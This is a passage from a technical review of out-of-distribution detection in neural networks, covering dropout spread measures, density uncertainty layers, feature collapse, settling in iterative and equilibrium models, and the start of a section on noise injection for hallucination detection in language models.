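Nguyen and colleagues suggest that OOD inputs produce shorter vectors because they lack the features the network has learned to detect, so fewer units become active. In their digit network, Euclidean spread rose with the length of the output vector, and the relationship was nearly the same for digits and letters. Measuring the spread therefore added little to what can be learned from a single run without dropout.

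This relationship is expected from the dropout formula, because doubling all the activations in a layer also doubles the standard deviation of the noise. In the cubic regression, by contrast, the OOD inputs had the largest activations, so their dropout spread was wider. Euclidean spread can therefore be higher or lower for OOD inputs, depending on how strongly they activate the network.

However, OOD inputs often have shorter vectors. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks that represent images as points inside a ball with a curved geometry. In-distribution images generally lay near the edge, and most OOD images closer to the centre.

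Cosine distance removes the effect of length, but that alone doesn't explain why letters had wider clouds. One plausible reason is that the active units push the output in different directions. Suppose four active units contribute to two outputs, and dropout switches off one of the units.

| Input | Contributions of the four units | Output before | Output after | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
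|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0) | (12, 0) | (9, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 0.05 |

Losing the unit changes the unfamiliar input's direction because that unit supported only one of the two outputs. The familiar input moves further but keeps its direction. The example leaves out the rescaling of the remaining units, which would not affect direction. An ambiguous digit could produce the same disagreement, so cosine spread may still mix aleatoric uncertainty with unfamiliarity.

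Cosine spread also contains information that the softmax probabilities lack. The outputs (1, 0) and (11, 10) give identical probabilities, so two runs with these outputs agree completely as measured by mutual information, but their cosine distance is 0.26. Nguyen and colleagues count this as an advantage, and in their simulations the cosine measure added new information. But these outputs differ only by a shift of 10 in every value, and ordinary classifier training does not determine such shifts. The extra information may be useful in practice, but training does not ensure that it reflects how familiar the input is.

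Neither measure can detect an input that activates no units, because dropout has nothing to switch off. Nguyen and colleagues add 0.000001 to every activation to avoid dividing by zero. If all the hidden vectors are zero, this makes them identical non-zero vectors with a cosine spread of zero, so the detector would treat the input as perfectly stable.

### Results on images, text and malware

In their main tests, Andre Nguyen and colleagues combined the cosine spreads from all layers with three measures of the dropout outputs: entropy, mutual information and top probability. They then trained a small classifier, either a logistic regression or a random forest of 500 decision trees, on labelled examples of in-distribution and OOD inputs. The results therefore aren't comparable with those of detectors that never see OOD data. In the image and text tests, the OOD test data came from different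 datasets or languages than the OOD training examples, but in the malware tests both came from the same collection.

For images, they trained the small classifier on one of three OOD sets (letters, clothing or cursive Japanese characters) and tested it on the other two. With 1,000 training examples of each kind, AUROC was 0.96 to 0.97 with the three output measures alone and 0.97 to 0.99 with the spreads added. With ten examples of each kind, it was 0.94 to 0.97 without the spreads and 0.95 to 0.98 with them. Spectral normalisation improved detection further.

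In the harder text test, the main network learned to identify which of six European languages a short character sequence came from. The OOD languages were Basque, Polish, Luganda, Finnish, Tongan and Xhosa, all written in the Latin alphabet. The spreads raised AUROC by 0.06 on average. For malware, the main network took the raw bytes of files as input and had dropout only in its last layers. One OOD set contained 363 files from malware families absent from the training data, and the other contained older malware collected by a Brazilian financial institution.

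| Experiment | Small classifier | Examples of each kind | AUROC, output measures | AUROC, spreads added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, Tongan | Random forest | 100 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| New malware families | Random forest | 100 | 0.757 | 0.791 |
| New malware families | Logistic regression | 25 | 0.778 | 0.766 |
| Brazilian malware | Random forest | 100 | 0.724 | 0.839 |

On new malware families, the logistic regression did slightly worse with the spreads than without them when it had 25 or 50 examples of each kind, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The larger gains with random forests suggest that unfamiliarity does not simply increase with spread.

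They also tested how well the spread reflects how unfamiliar an input is. Catalan is closely related to several of the training languages, while Basque has no known relatives. The combined cosine spread was higher for Basque than for Catalan, although the values for the two languages overlapped a good deal, and mutual information hardly distinguished them.

The aim was an improvement that takes little extra work for networks that already use dropout, rather than the best possible detector. The main comparison is with measures of the softmax outputs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a single run of the network could provide. The output energy, which reflects the overall level of the outputs before softmax, might supply some of the information those measures miss.

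Larger networks provide some evidence too. *Investigation into using stochastic embedding representations* (2026) measured the dropout variance of the image features used to compute FID. The test images included ImageNet photographs altered to increasing degrees and images from other collections. The variance correlated with how far the images were from the training data, but the strength of the correlation depended on which variance the researchers used.

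### Using the reversal as a signal

A second group, Anthony Nguyen, Aldea and colleagues (2025), uses this reversal to detect OOD inputs. In *Stochastic Embeddings*, they found that random perturbations produce higher variance in the hidden vectors of in-distribution data than in those of OOD data. They explain this with high-dimensional geometry and treat low variance as evidence that an input is OOD.

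A short calculation for dropout leads to the same pattern. If we apply two independent masks to a hidden vector h, the average squared distance between the results is

2σ²‖h‖², with σ² = p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.1, σ² is 1/9, so two masked copies are typically about 4.7 apart if h has length 10 and about 0.9 apart if it has length 2. In a layer with many active units of similar size, the random contributions of single units average out, and nearly every pair lies close to its typical distance. A few runs are therefore enough to estimate the variance quite precisely. However, at a fixed p this variance depends only on the length of h, which one run without noise gives exactly.

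Anthony Nguyen and colleagues also found that in-distribution and OOD data separate better when each vector is divided by its length, which projects it onto the unit hypersphere. The squared Euclidean distance between two projected vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This is twice the cosine distance, so the projection is closely related to the other group's remedy.

When many units are active, the cosine distance between two masked copies of h is close to p for any input. At p = 0.1, it is about 0.1 for both the long vector and the short one. Projecting onto the hypersphere removes length, so fresh dropout noise in a wide layer then carries almost no information about the input. A useful signal can appear only if few units are active or after the noise has passed through further weights, as in the example with four units.

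The two papers agree that in-distribution clouds can be wider by ordinary distance. Andre Nguyen and colleagues treat length as a distraction and measure direction instead, while Anthony Nguyen and colleagues use the difference in variance as evidence. The papers would conflict only if in-distribution clouds were also wider after normalisation, because the cosine measurements on digits and letters found them narrower. Better separation on the hypersphere does not by itself show which clouds are wider.

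A detector can also keep part of a hidden vector's length. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* replaces a hidden vector z by z/‖z‖^β. The vector is unchanged when β = 0 and lies on the unit hypersphere when β = 1. At β = 0.5, vectors of length 10 and 2 shrink to about 3.2 and 1.4, which keeps some of the difference in length.

In later work, the sensitivity of the predictions goes the other way from the variance of the hidden vectors. Anthony Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the predictions are more sensitive to small changes for OOD inputs. They measure this with the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much the output probabilities change when something in the network changes slightly. For the weights of a final softmax layer, for example, the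 trace is

‖h‖² (1 − Σ_k p_k²)

where h is the last hidden vector and p_k are the class probabilities. The first factor is the squared length, and the second measures uncertainty about the class. Multiplying them can hide a difference. With length 10 and probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 the trace is 1.98, and with length 2 and probabilities of 0.5 each it is 2.00. The second input's shorter vector almost exactly cancels its greater uncertainty. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues also found limitations in the multiplied form and moved to scores that add the two signals.

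Another approach measures how much dropout an input can tolerate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes a method called Rate-In, which assumes that dropout disrupts the processing of OOD inputs more easily than that of in-distribution inputs. For each input and layer, Rate-In estimates the mutual information between the layer's input and output without dropout. It repeats the estimate with dropout on, averaging over five runs, and adjusts the dropout rate p to preserve the flow of information. It then fixes the rates, makes 30 predictions and measures their variance.

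The adjustment partly offsets that variance, because a fragile input gets a lower dropout rate, and less noise makes its predictions vary less. A detector of this kind therefore has to use the chosen rates and the process that produced them, as well as the final spread of the predictions.

### Making the variance follow the data

Dropout noise depends on the weights and activations, and neither has to reflect how common an input was in training. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, instead require a network's variance to be proportional to an energy fitted to the training data. Their model case is Bayesian linear regression, in which this happens automatically. With N training inputs and outputs whose noise has variance 1/β, the variance of a prediction at x is

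1/β + (2/(βN)) E(x), with E(x) = ½ xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

Here Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the training inputs, with a small correction from the prior on the weights. With β = 1 and 100 one-dimensional training inputs whose mean square is 4, the energy term adds 0.01 to the variance at x = 2 and 0.25 at x = 10.

A density uncertainty layer applies the same idea to the activations h that enter it. For output unit j, it computes

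w_j · h + ε_j √E(h) + η_j

where ε_j and η_j are random numbers with mean 0 and learned variances γ_j and β_j. The variance of the result is γ_j E(h) + β_j. The noise is additive, but the energy of the activations determines its size. Training fits the energy to the activations at the same time as it trains the network to predict.

Park and Blei tested the case that Perski's regression left out, a gap in the middle of the training data. Common variational methods produced flat or collapsed uncertainty in the gap, while density uncertainty layers produced high uncertainty.

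For example, suppose the training inputs lie around −2 and 2, and the hidden vector is (1, |x|), where |x| has mean 2 and variance 0.1 over the training data. Both output weights are 1. The dropout variance is in units of σ².

| Input | Hidden vector | Dropout variance | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 20.5 |
| 10 | (1, 10) | 101 | 320.5 |

Dropout makes the network more certain in the gap than at the training inputs because the hidden vector is shorter in the gap. The energy is high in the gap because the two hidden values almost always occur in a ratio of about one to two during training, and (1, 0) does not have that ratio.

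Like the energy, the dropout variance is a quadratic function of the activations, but its coefficients are the squared weights instead of statistics of the data. The weights reflect which features matter for the task, so the variance can be large for a common feature that matters and small for a rare one that doesn't.

Park and Blei report more reliable uncertainty estimates and robust OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their mathematical guarantee is weaker for whole networks than for single layers. For residual networks, where each block adds its result to its input, they proved that under some conditions the output variance is at least a constant times the average total energy. An input with very high energy therefore can't have a very low variance, but familiar inputs could have a high variance too.

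The energy model can more than double a layer's computation because it needs a matrix product about as large as the layer's own. Replacing the full covariance with a mixture of simpler ones reduces the computation, and the number of components can be as low as about 1% of the layer's width with little loss.

If the variance of a layer is γE(h) + β, a detector can use E(h) directly instead of estimating the variance from samples. This is faster, because the layer has already calculated E(h), and it avoids sampling error. Sampling is still useful for averaging predictions or propagating uncertainty through later layers.

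### Fitting a density to the activations

We can also leave the network deterministic and fit a density to its activations after training. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) record one layer's activations z for the training data and reduce them to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis. For a classifier, they then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions for each predicted class. They weight each mixture by how often the network predicts its class and add them to get p(z), then score a new input by its surprise, −log p(z). The network runs only once per input.

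The choice of layer matters. In a deterministic network, later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones:

H(x) ≥ H(z_0) ≥ H(z_1) ≥ ...

where H is entropy and z_0, z_1, ... are successive hidden layers. Postels and colleagues found that densities in early layers flag more new data as OOD. Densities in later layers are more permissive and behave more like ensembles, in which several separately trained networks make predictions.

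Whether permissiveness is a fault depends on what the score is for. Postels and colleagues object to equating OOD detection with epistemic uncertainty. They want uncertainty to be high only for unfamiliar inputs that make the network perform worse. If a classifier reads slightly blurred digits as accurately as sharp ones, its epistemic uncertainty should stay low, but it might still be reasonable for an OOD detector to flag the blurred digits.

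Early layers have so many dimensions that fitting a density directly to their activations is impractical, and compressing the activations discards information. The fitted distribution may also have the wrong shape. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* tested Gaussian-based scores on many large pretrained networks and found them unreliable on some. Their performance can change considerably with the pretraining data and fine-tuning.

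### Feature collapse

A classifier learns to discard information that doesn't help with its task. This can make the activations of OOD inputs indistinguishable from those of training data, which researchers call feature collapse. For example, suppose a network takes two numbers as input, the second number was always 0 in training, and the hidden layer uses only the first. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 50) then produce the same hidden vector, although (3, 50) is far from the training data.

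If a hidden layer maps an in-distribution input and an out-of-distribution input to the same vector, adding noise at that layer or any later one cannot separate them. Each noisy state depends only on the shared vector and on random numbers independent of the input, so both inputs produce the same distribution of samples at every later layer. Any score computed from these samples, such as their spread, energy or disagreement, has an AUROC of 0.5 for this pair, however many times the network runs. A density fitted to the shared layer also fails, because it assigns both inputs the same value.

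Real networks rarely map two images to exactly the same vector, but adding noise also doesn't help under partial collapse, when the vectors are nearly the same. Suppose a familiar input has a hidden value of 1.0 and an OOD input has 1.1. A single run without noise ranks them correctly. With additive noise of standard deviation 1, one sample of each gives the right order only 52.8% of the time. Averaging 10,000 samples of each makes the right order almost certain again, but this is no better than the single run without noise.

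Adding noise before two inputs collapse to the same hidden value can sometimes help distinguish them. Suppose a hidden unit computes x − 3 max(0, x − 2). The inputs 1 and 2.5 both give the value 1, but the slope is 1 at the first and −2 at the second. Input noise with a variance of 0.01 produces a hidden variance of 0.01 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so the variance distinguishes the inputs even though their hidden values are the same. This only works if the network still responds to the relevant change. If it completely ignores the second input variable, as in the previous example, adding noise to that variable has no effect.

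This is a reason to measure clouds at every layer, as Andre Nguyen and colleagues do, instead of only at the last one. They point out that the vectors for letters and digits differed in length and in how their directions varied, so the tight clouds for letters were not a case of feature collapse. The Euclidean measure combined the two differences badly.

Near-OOD inputs, like the dogs that overlapped with cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues, are the most likely to collapse. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) compares networks that were trained with different loss functions and that all classified more than 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In two-dimensional projections of the networks' activations, near-OOD images often lay close to clusters of familiar images, while far-OOD images tended to lie further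 away. Such projections distort distances, so they are only suggestive, but the networks' high accuracy did not prevent the overlap.

Preventing collapse requires changing how the network learns. Spectral normalisation alone is not enough, because it limits how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs but not how much it can shrink it. A layer that gives the same output for every input satisfies this limit. Residual networks can also provide a lower limit. If a block computes h + g(h), and g never multiplies a distance by more than 0.5, the block keeps at least half of the distance between any two inputs. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth, so ten such blocks may keep only about a thousandth of the original distance.

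Postels and colleagues tried another remedy, adding a second network that reconstructs the input from the hidden activations. A layer that ignored part of the input would make this reconstruction worse, so training encourages the layer to keep more information. This improved OOD detection, but the uncertainty matched the network's errors less clearly on inputs near the training data. They warn that tuning hidden layers for OOD detection can make them worse at indicating when the network is likely to be wrong.

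## Networks that iterate until they settle

Some networks feed their output back in and repeat the same computation until the result stops changing. This produces a sequence of states without any added noise. A detector can measure how quickly the sequence settles and which states it passes through. It needs only one sequence per input, whereas dropout detectors add noise and compare many runs, and its measurements have no sampling error.

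*Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced a well-known design of this kind, which replaces a stack of layers with a single function f. The output for an input x is the fixed point z* = f(z*, x). According to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), the number of steps needed to reach this point depends on how difficult the input is and how strongly f contracts (shrinks the distance between states).

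### Speed and distance

Suppose each step multiplies the distance to rest by a fixed factor ρ. A starting distance e_0 then shrinks to e_0 ρⁿ after n steps, so the number of steps needed to come within a distance ε is

n = log(ε/e_0) / log ρ

rounded up. The table counts the steps needed to come within 0.01 of rest. With a negative factor, the state overshoots and lands on the other side each time. The last column is the variance of the first three states after a start at distance 1.

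| Factor ρ | Steps from distance 1 | Steps from distance 10 | Variance of three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 | 0.005 |
| −0.9 | 44 | 66 | 0.591 |

When the error halves at each step, starting ten times farther away adds only 3 or 4 steps, depending on rounding. Starting from the original distance but keeping 90% of the error at each step, instead of half, adds 37. Settling speed therefore depends more on local contraction than on distance. In the earlier example with one hidden unit, every input had the same contraction factor of 0.9, so only distance could change the number of steps.

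If the state moves down the gradient of an energy, ρ near rest is 1 minus the step size times the energy's curvature. With a step size of 0.02, a curvature of 5 gives a ρ of 0.9 and a curvature of 25 gives 0.5. Langevin samples at temperature 1 would have variances of 0.2 and 0.04 in these two valleys. In a flat valley, the state settles slowly and the samples spread widely, so a noise-free run can provide much of the information that sampling would. Neither method can detect a part of the energy that depends only on the input, like x²/10 in the earlier example.

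### Variance over successive outputs

Durasov, Oner and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks*, used the path as an uncertainty signal. Their networks take an input x and their own previous output, starting from zeros:

y_i = f(x, y_{i−1})

Training pushes every output y_1, ..., y_N towards the correct answer. At test time, the uncertainty is the variance of these outputs, computed for each pixel or mesh point and then averaged. The road network used three iterations.

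This is variance along one path, unlike the spread of samples from a stationary distribution. Without noise, a settled network stays at a single point, so it has no spread. The intended signal here is the drift of the early states, which was misleading in the earlier Langevin example.

The first OOD test used a network trained to find roads in satellite images of cities. The OOD images came from a second collection, covering Massachusetts, which Durasov and colleagues describe as mostly rural. Two further tests used networks that predict the airflow around wing sections and cars. The OOD inputs in those tests were the 200 shapes with the best aerodynamic performance, which the researchers had kept out of training. They also trained classifiers on MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The table gives AUROC.

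| Test | Dropout | Ensemble of five | Successive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 0.613 | 0.670 | 0.671 |
| Wing sections | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Cars | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 0.615 | 0.895 | 0.896 |

Successive outputs did better than dropout in every test and about as well as the ensemble, except on cars. They also took less time than the ensemble. The iterative road network took 2.8 times as long to train and 2.7 times as long to run as a single ordinary network, while the ensemble took five times as long for both. However, the road result is weak for all three methods, and the clothing test is easy.

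Durasov and colleagues also measured how strongly the uncertainty correlated with the size of the error on each network's own type of data. On the Massachusetts roads, the correlation was 0.87 for successive outputs, 0.76 for the ensemble and 0.33 for dropout. On the city roads, the ensemble was slightly better (0.79 against 0.75).

They treat high variance as a sign of slow convergence, and they found that OOD wing sections and cars generally took more iterations to converge. But a path that converges slowly can also have low variance. In the scalar table, the path with a factor of 0.9 has only a fifth of the variance of the path with 0.5, because it has hardly moved after three steps. The slower path has the larger variance only when at least nine states are included. Variance is also much more sensitive to the starting distance than the step count is. Starting ten times farther away makes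 the variance a hundred times as large.

Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. By analogy with autoencoders, they interpret each update as a step up the gradient of log p(y | x), and expect this density to be flatter for OOD inputs. But a flatter density has smaller gradients, which would make the outputs move less. A simpler explanation is that training forces successive outputs to agree on inputs like the training data, but not on other inputs. The outputs then act like a small ensemble with shared weights.

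The signal also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Durasov and colleagues trained a network on a sine curve for x between 1 and 6, with noise that increased with x. The outputs converged quickly at x = 2 but slowly at x = 5, where the training data were noisier. They converged slowly or erratically at x = −2 and x = 7, which are outside the training range. A detector based on this variance could therefore reject familiar inputs whose correct output is hard to predict.

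### Autoencoders and their attractors

A trained autoencoder can be used as an iterative network. Its encoder E compresses an image into a latent vector z, and its decoder D reconstructs the image from z. Feeding the reconstruction back into the encoder gives a new latent vector, and repeating this may lead to an attractor, as in a Hopfield network.

Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, combined this idea with dropout. They trained autoencoders for 25,000 epochs on only 250 images per class so that training images would become attractors, although they did not check whether this happened. For each test image, they drew 20 dropout masks. With each mask held fixed, they passed the image through the autoencoder twice and classified the final latent vector. The score was the entropy of the average class probabilities. A familiar image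 should end up in the same class under every mask, while an unfamiliar one may end up in several.

This table compares AUROC for an ordinary classifier with dropout and for the autoencoder with one or two passes.

| Training data | OOD data | Dropout classifier | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.900 | 0.615 | 0.745 |
| Digits | Characters from other alphabets | 0.934 | 0.326 | 0.644 |
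| Clothing | Digits | 0.854 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.560 | 0.775 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Car interiors | CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.734 | 0.954 |

The second pass helped in most cases, sometimes by a lot, so repeating the map added information. The method was much better than dropout on traffic signs and car interiors, but much worse on digits. For characters from other alphabets, its FPR95 was 99.4%. Many of these characters probably settled into the same digit under every mask, which would make them score as familiar. Dias Da Cruz and colleagues suggested that the path of the latent vector might be a useful additional signal.

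Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, developed this suggestion without dropout. They repeat the map

z_new = E(D(z))

and treat the displacement E(D(z)) − z as an arrow attached to each latent vector. Together, the arrows form a vector field that needs no further training. The map tends to contract near the training data, because the latent vector is small, because weight decay keeps the weights small, and because many autoencoders learn to reconstruct images from noisy or partly hidden versions.

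A one-dimensional denoising autoencoder shows why these arrows might be informative. If the data follow N(0, 1) and each input has noise of variance 0.25 added to it, the best reconstruction of a noisy value x is 0.8x, so the arrow is −0.2x. This is proportional to the gradient of the log density of the data, which is −x, so the arrow points towards more probable values. It is ten times as long at x = 10 as at x = 1.

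Fumero and colleagues present a more general theorem that the arrows are locally proportional to the gradient of log q(z), where q is the density of the training data's latent vectors. The theorem assumes that q is smooth and concentrated on the map's fixed points, that the map shrinks all distances in a surrounding region, and that training found the best trade-off between reconstruction error and a penalty on the map's sensitivity.

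The detailed proof doesn't establish that the arrow is proportional to the gradient of log q. Its main lemma shows only that their inner product is positive, which means that the arrow points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest increase but doesn't determine the arrow's length. The assumptions are also very restrictive. A map that shrinks all distances in a region can have only one fixed point there, because two fixed points would have to move closer together while staying in place. If q is concentrated on the fixed points, nearly all the latent vectors in that region must lie close to a single point. The theorem therefore describes the neighbourhood of one attractor at most, and does not justify using the field to compare inputs from different parts of the latent space.

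The field is not necessarily the gradient of an energy either. According to Fumero and colleagues, that requires a symmetric Jacobian, which can occur when the encoder and decoder share weights. In other autoencoders, the paths may still be useful, but they don't follow the gradient of an energy.

### Distances to familiar attractors

Their OOD experiment used a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet to fill in hidden parts of images. They repeated the map on 2,000 training images until each latent vector settled at an attractor. For a test image, they repeated the map in the same way and averaged the distance from each point on its path to the nearest training attractor. A large average indicates an OOD image.

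The comparison methods were the average distance to the 2,000 nearest training images in latent space, the Mahalanobis distance, and the reconstruction error. The table gives AUROC for four OOD collections.

| Score | Scenes (SUN397) | Scenes (Places365) | Textures | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 nearest neighbours | 0.426 | 0.324 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
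| Reconstruction error | 0.495 | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.236 |
| Path to attractors | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.913 |

The path score was clearly the best, with an FPR95 between 26% and 30% on every collection, but the comparison was weak. Averaging over 2,000 neighbours measures how far an image is from a large part of the training data, and gives little indication of whether a similar training image exists. A nearest-neighbour score with few neighbours would have been a stronger baseline.

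It's also unclear how much of the result comes from the settling. If a path starts at distance 1 from a training attractor and settles there, its average distance until it comes within 0.01 of the attractor is 0.25 when each step halves the distance and 0.22 when each step reduces it by 10%. The slower path has far more points, but dividing by their number cancels nearly all the effect of speed. When the path starts at distance 10 and each step halves the distance, the average is 1.8. So the score mostly reflects how far the path starts from a familiar attractor. Scoring the starting point alone, by its distance to the same attractors, would show whether the rest of the path adds anything.

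Fumero and colleagues found some evidence that paths preserve information that endpoints lose. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST and iterated its map from both training images and random noise. As training progressed, the two sets of attractors became more alike, but the paths leading to them became easier to tell apart.

They also tested the step formula on an MNIST autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent vector, using the contraction measured at each attractor. The predicted and actual step counts had a correlation of 0.67. The errors were larger for inputs that started far from the attractor, where the contraction can be quite different. This is a problem for a detector because many OOD inputs may start far away.

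### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built transformers that make predictions by settling. The network computes an energy E(x, y) for a context x and a candidate prediction y, such as a distribution over the next word. It starts from a random y and lowers the energy by gradient descent on y. In training, the final y is compared with the correct answer, and the error is backpropagated through every descent step to adjust the weights.

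The evidence on uncertainty consists of examples from two sentences and one video. In the sentences, easily predicted words such as "the" and "but" had lower energies during the descent, while words such as "fox" and "problem" had higher energies that did not converge. In the video, the energy was high while the frame was mostly empty, fell when someone placed a blue garment in view, and rose again when it was removed. These examples concern how predictable the next word or frame is, which is different from whether the context is familiar.

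Energies for different contexts may not be comparable either. As with a classifier's output energy, training doesn't fix the overall level, because adding any function c(x) to the energy changes neither the descent nor the loss. The fall in energy from the first step to the last doesn't depend on c(x), so it would be safer to compare. Lee and colleagues, whose image model shares two authors with this work, train their energy by comparing real images with generated ones, and add a penalty that stops its overall level from drifting. They detect OOD inputs from the energy of a single evaluation, with no settling.

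Gladstone and colleagues did measure accuracy on shifted data. Their language model had a slightly worse perplexity than a standard transformer on its training distribution (33.4 against 31.4, where lower is better), but it did better on three of four other text collections, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). Combining extra descent steps with choosing the lowest-energy candidate helped more on collections with a larger shift. The team measured shift as the model's perplexity on the new text divided by its perplexity on the training distribution, so the measure may partly reflect how difficult the text is.

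For images, Gladstone and colleagues trained the model to remove noise and then tested it with the noise level doubled. At the original noise level, image quality was 27.3 decibels, compared with 26.6 for a diffusion transformer, a standard type of image generator. At double the noise, the scores were 23.3 and 19.6. These results suggest that settling can help a network cope with shifted inputs. Whether it can detect such inputs is unknown from this work, which reports no detection score for these models.

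### Unfamiliar inputs that settle quickly

An OOD input can start close to a familiar attractor, especially if feature collapse has made its latent vector resemble those of the training data. It then settles as quickly as a normal input and reaches the same attractor. Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that OOD inputs may share an attractor with training images, and expect some of them to converge faster. A detector that flagged only slow settling would miss these inputs.

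Other OOD inputs hardly move at all. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the example of training data on the line where both coordinates are equal. A simple autoencoder can learn to keep only an input's position along this line. If the training points lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input (100, 100) is far from them but still on the line, so the autoencoder reproduces it exactly, which makes it a fixed point. The point (0, 1), much closer to the data, moves to (0.5, 0.5) in one step and then stops.

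Bouman and Heskes proved that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. In experiments, they found the same behaviour in nonlinear autoencoders on small artificial datasets and real images. The fixed point (100, 100) is far from all the training attractors, so its distance to them could still be used to detect it, but the number of steps and the distance travelled could not.

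### Familiar inputs that settle slowly

A network that takes many iterations to settle can still reach a correct answer. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on small problems solve larger ones by iterating for longer. A larger maze, for example, comes from a different distribution, so flagging it as OOD would be correct. But if the aim is to find inputs on which the network fails, flagging a maze that the network solves slowly is a false alarm.

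Ordinary inputs also settle at different speeds. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines Ouro, a language model that passes its hidden states through the same layers up to four times. After each loop, a trained gate gives a probability of stopping. On Wikipedia text, the average probabilities for the four loops were 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. A detector that flagged every input that used all four loops would therefore reject roughly half of familiar text.

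A network can also settle without being certain. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports that another looped model, Huginn, settles by the middle of its loop. Its distribution over possible next words is then stable but can still be ambiguous.

Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) proved in *Autoencoding Dynamics* that the shape of the data also forces some autoencoders to move a few of their training images a long way. Suppose photographs show an object rotated through a full circle and the latent vector is a single number. Any continuous encoder must give two opposite points of the circle the same number. The decoder can output only one image for that number, so at least one of the two reconstructions must be wrong by at least the circle's radius. More training can't remove such points, although they can be confined to a very small part of the data.

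### Maps that do not settle

The detectors above work best when the repeated map has attractors, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it has any. *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante, 2024) points out that equilibrium models often have no guarantee that a fixed point exists or is unique. The result and the number of steps can depend on the starting state if there are several fixed points, and the state may cycle or keep growing if there are none.

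A path may also be too short to show whether it would settle. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) reports that, for a model trained with exact gradients, all the relative errors were still above 0.75 after eight iterations. The model reached its fixed points only in a setting with 18 iterations. A detector that stopped after eight would classify every input as unsettled.

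The number of steps also depends on how the model finds the fixed point. Equilibrium models often use a root-finding method that takes larger, more accurate steps than plain repetition. Newton's method would solve the scalar example in one step whether the factor was 0.5 or 0.9, so the step count would no longer distinguish the two cases. Step counts are therefore comparable only between runs with the same solver, starting state and tolerance.

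*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato, 2026) redesigns an equilibrium model so that, with suitable settings, it is guaranteed to converge to a fixed point for every input. The redesigned model ran up to 4.75 times as fast as the original on CIFAR-10, with slightly lower accuracy. However, such a guarantee leaves less room for a detector to identify OOD inputs by how slowly they settle. For example, if each step must more than halve the distance to the fixed point, any input that starts at distance 1 will be within 0.01 after at most seven steps.

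## Noise in the hidden layers of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, much as a classifier does for its classes. Researchers who add noise to these layers mostly do so to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. They have the model answer the same question several times, with new noise each time, and measure how much the answers differ.

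### Two sources of disagreement

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt without any noise in their hidden layers, because they usually pick each token at random from the softmax probabilities. This random choice doesn't change the hidden vectors or probabilities computed for a given text. The hidden vectors of two answers differ only once their tokens differ. Noise in the hidden layers, by contrast, changes the probabilities even when the text is the same.

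Suppose an answer depends on one choice between two tokens whose logits differ by 4. At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks the first token 99.97% of the time, so ten answers nearly always agree. If hidden noise changes the gap by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, all ten still agree about 98% of the time. On another question with the same gap, the later layers might amplify the noise to a standard deviation of 4, and all ten answers would agree about one time in six. Hidden noise can therefore distinguish two questions that give the same results under next-token sampling.

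### Answer entropy on arithmetic questions

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, tested noise injection on Llama-2-7B-chat, a model with 32 layers. For each answer, they drew a vector of random numbers uniformly between 0 and 0.07 and added it to the activations in layers 20 to 32.

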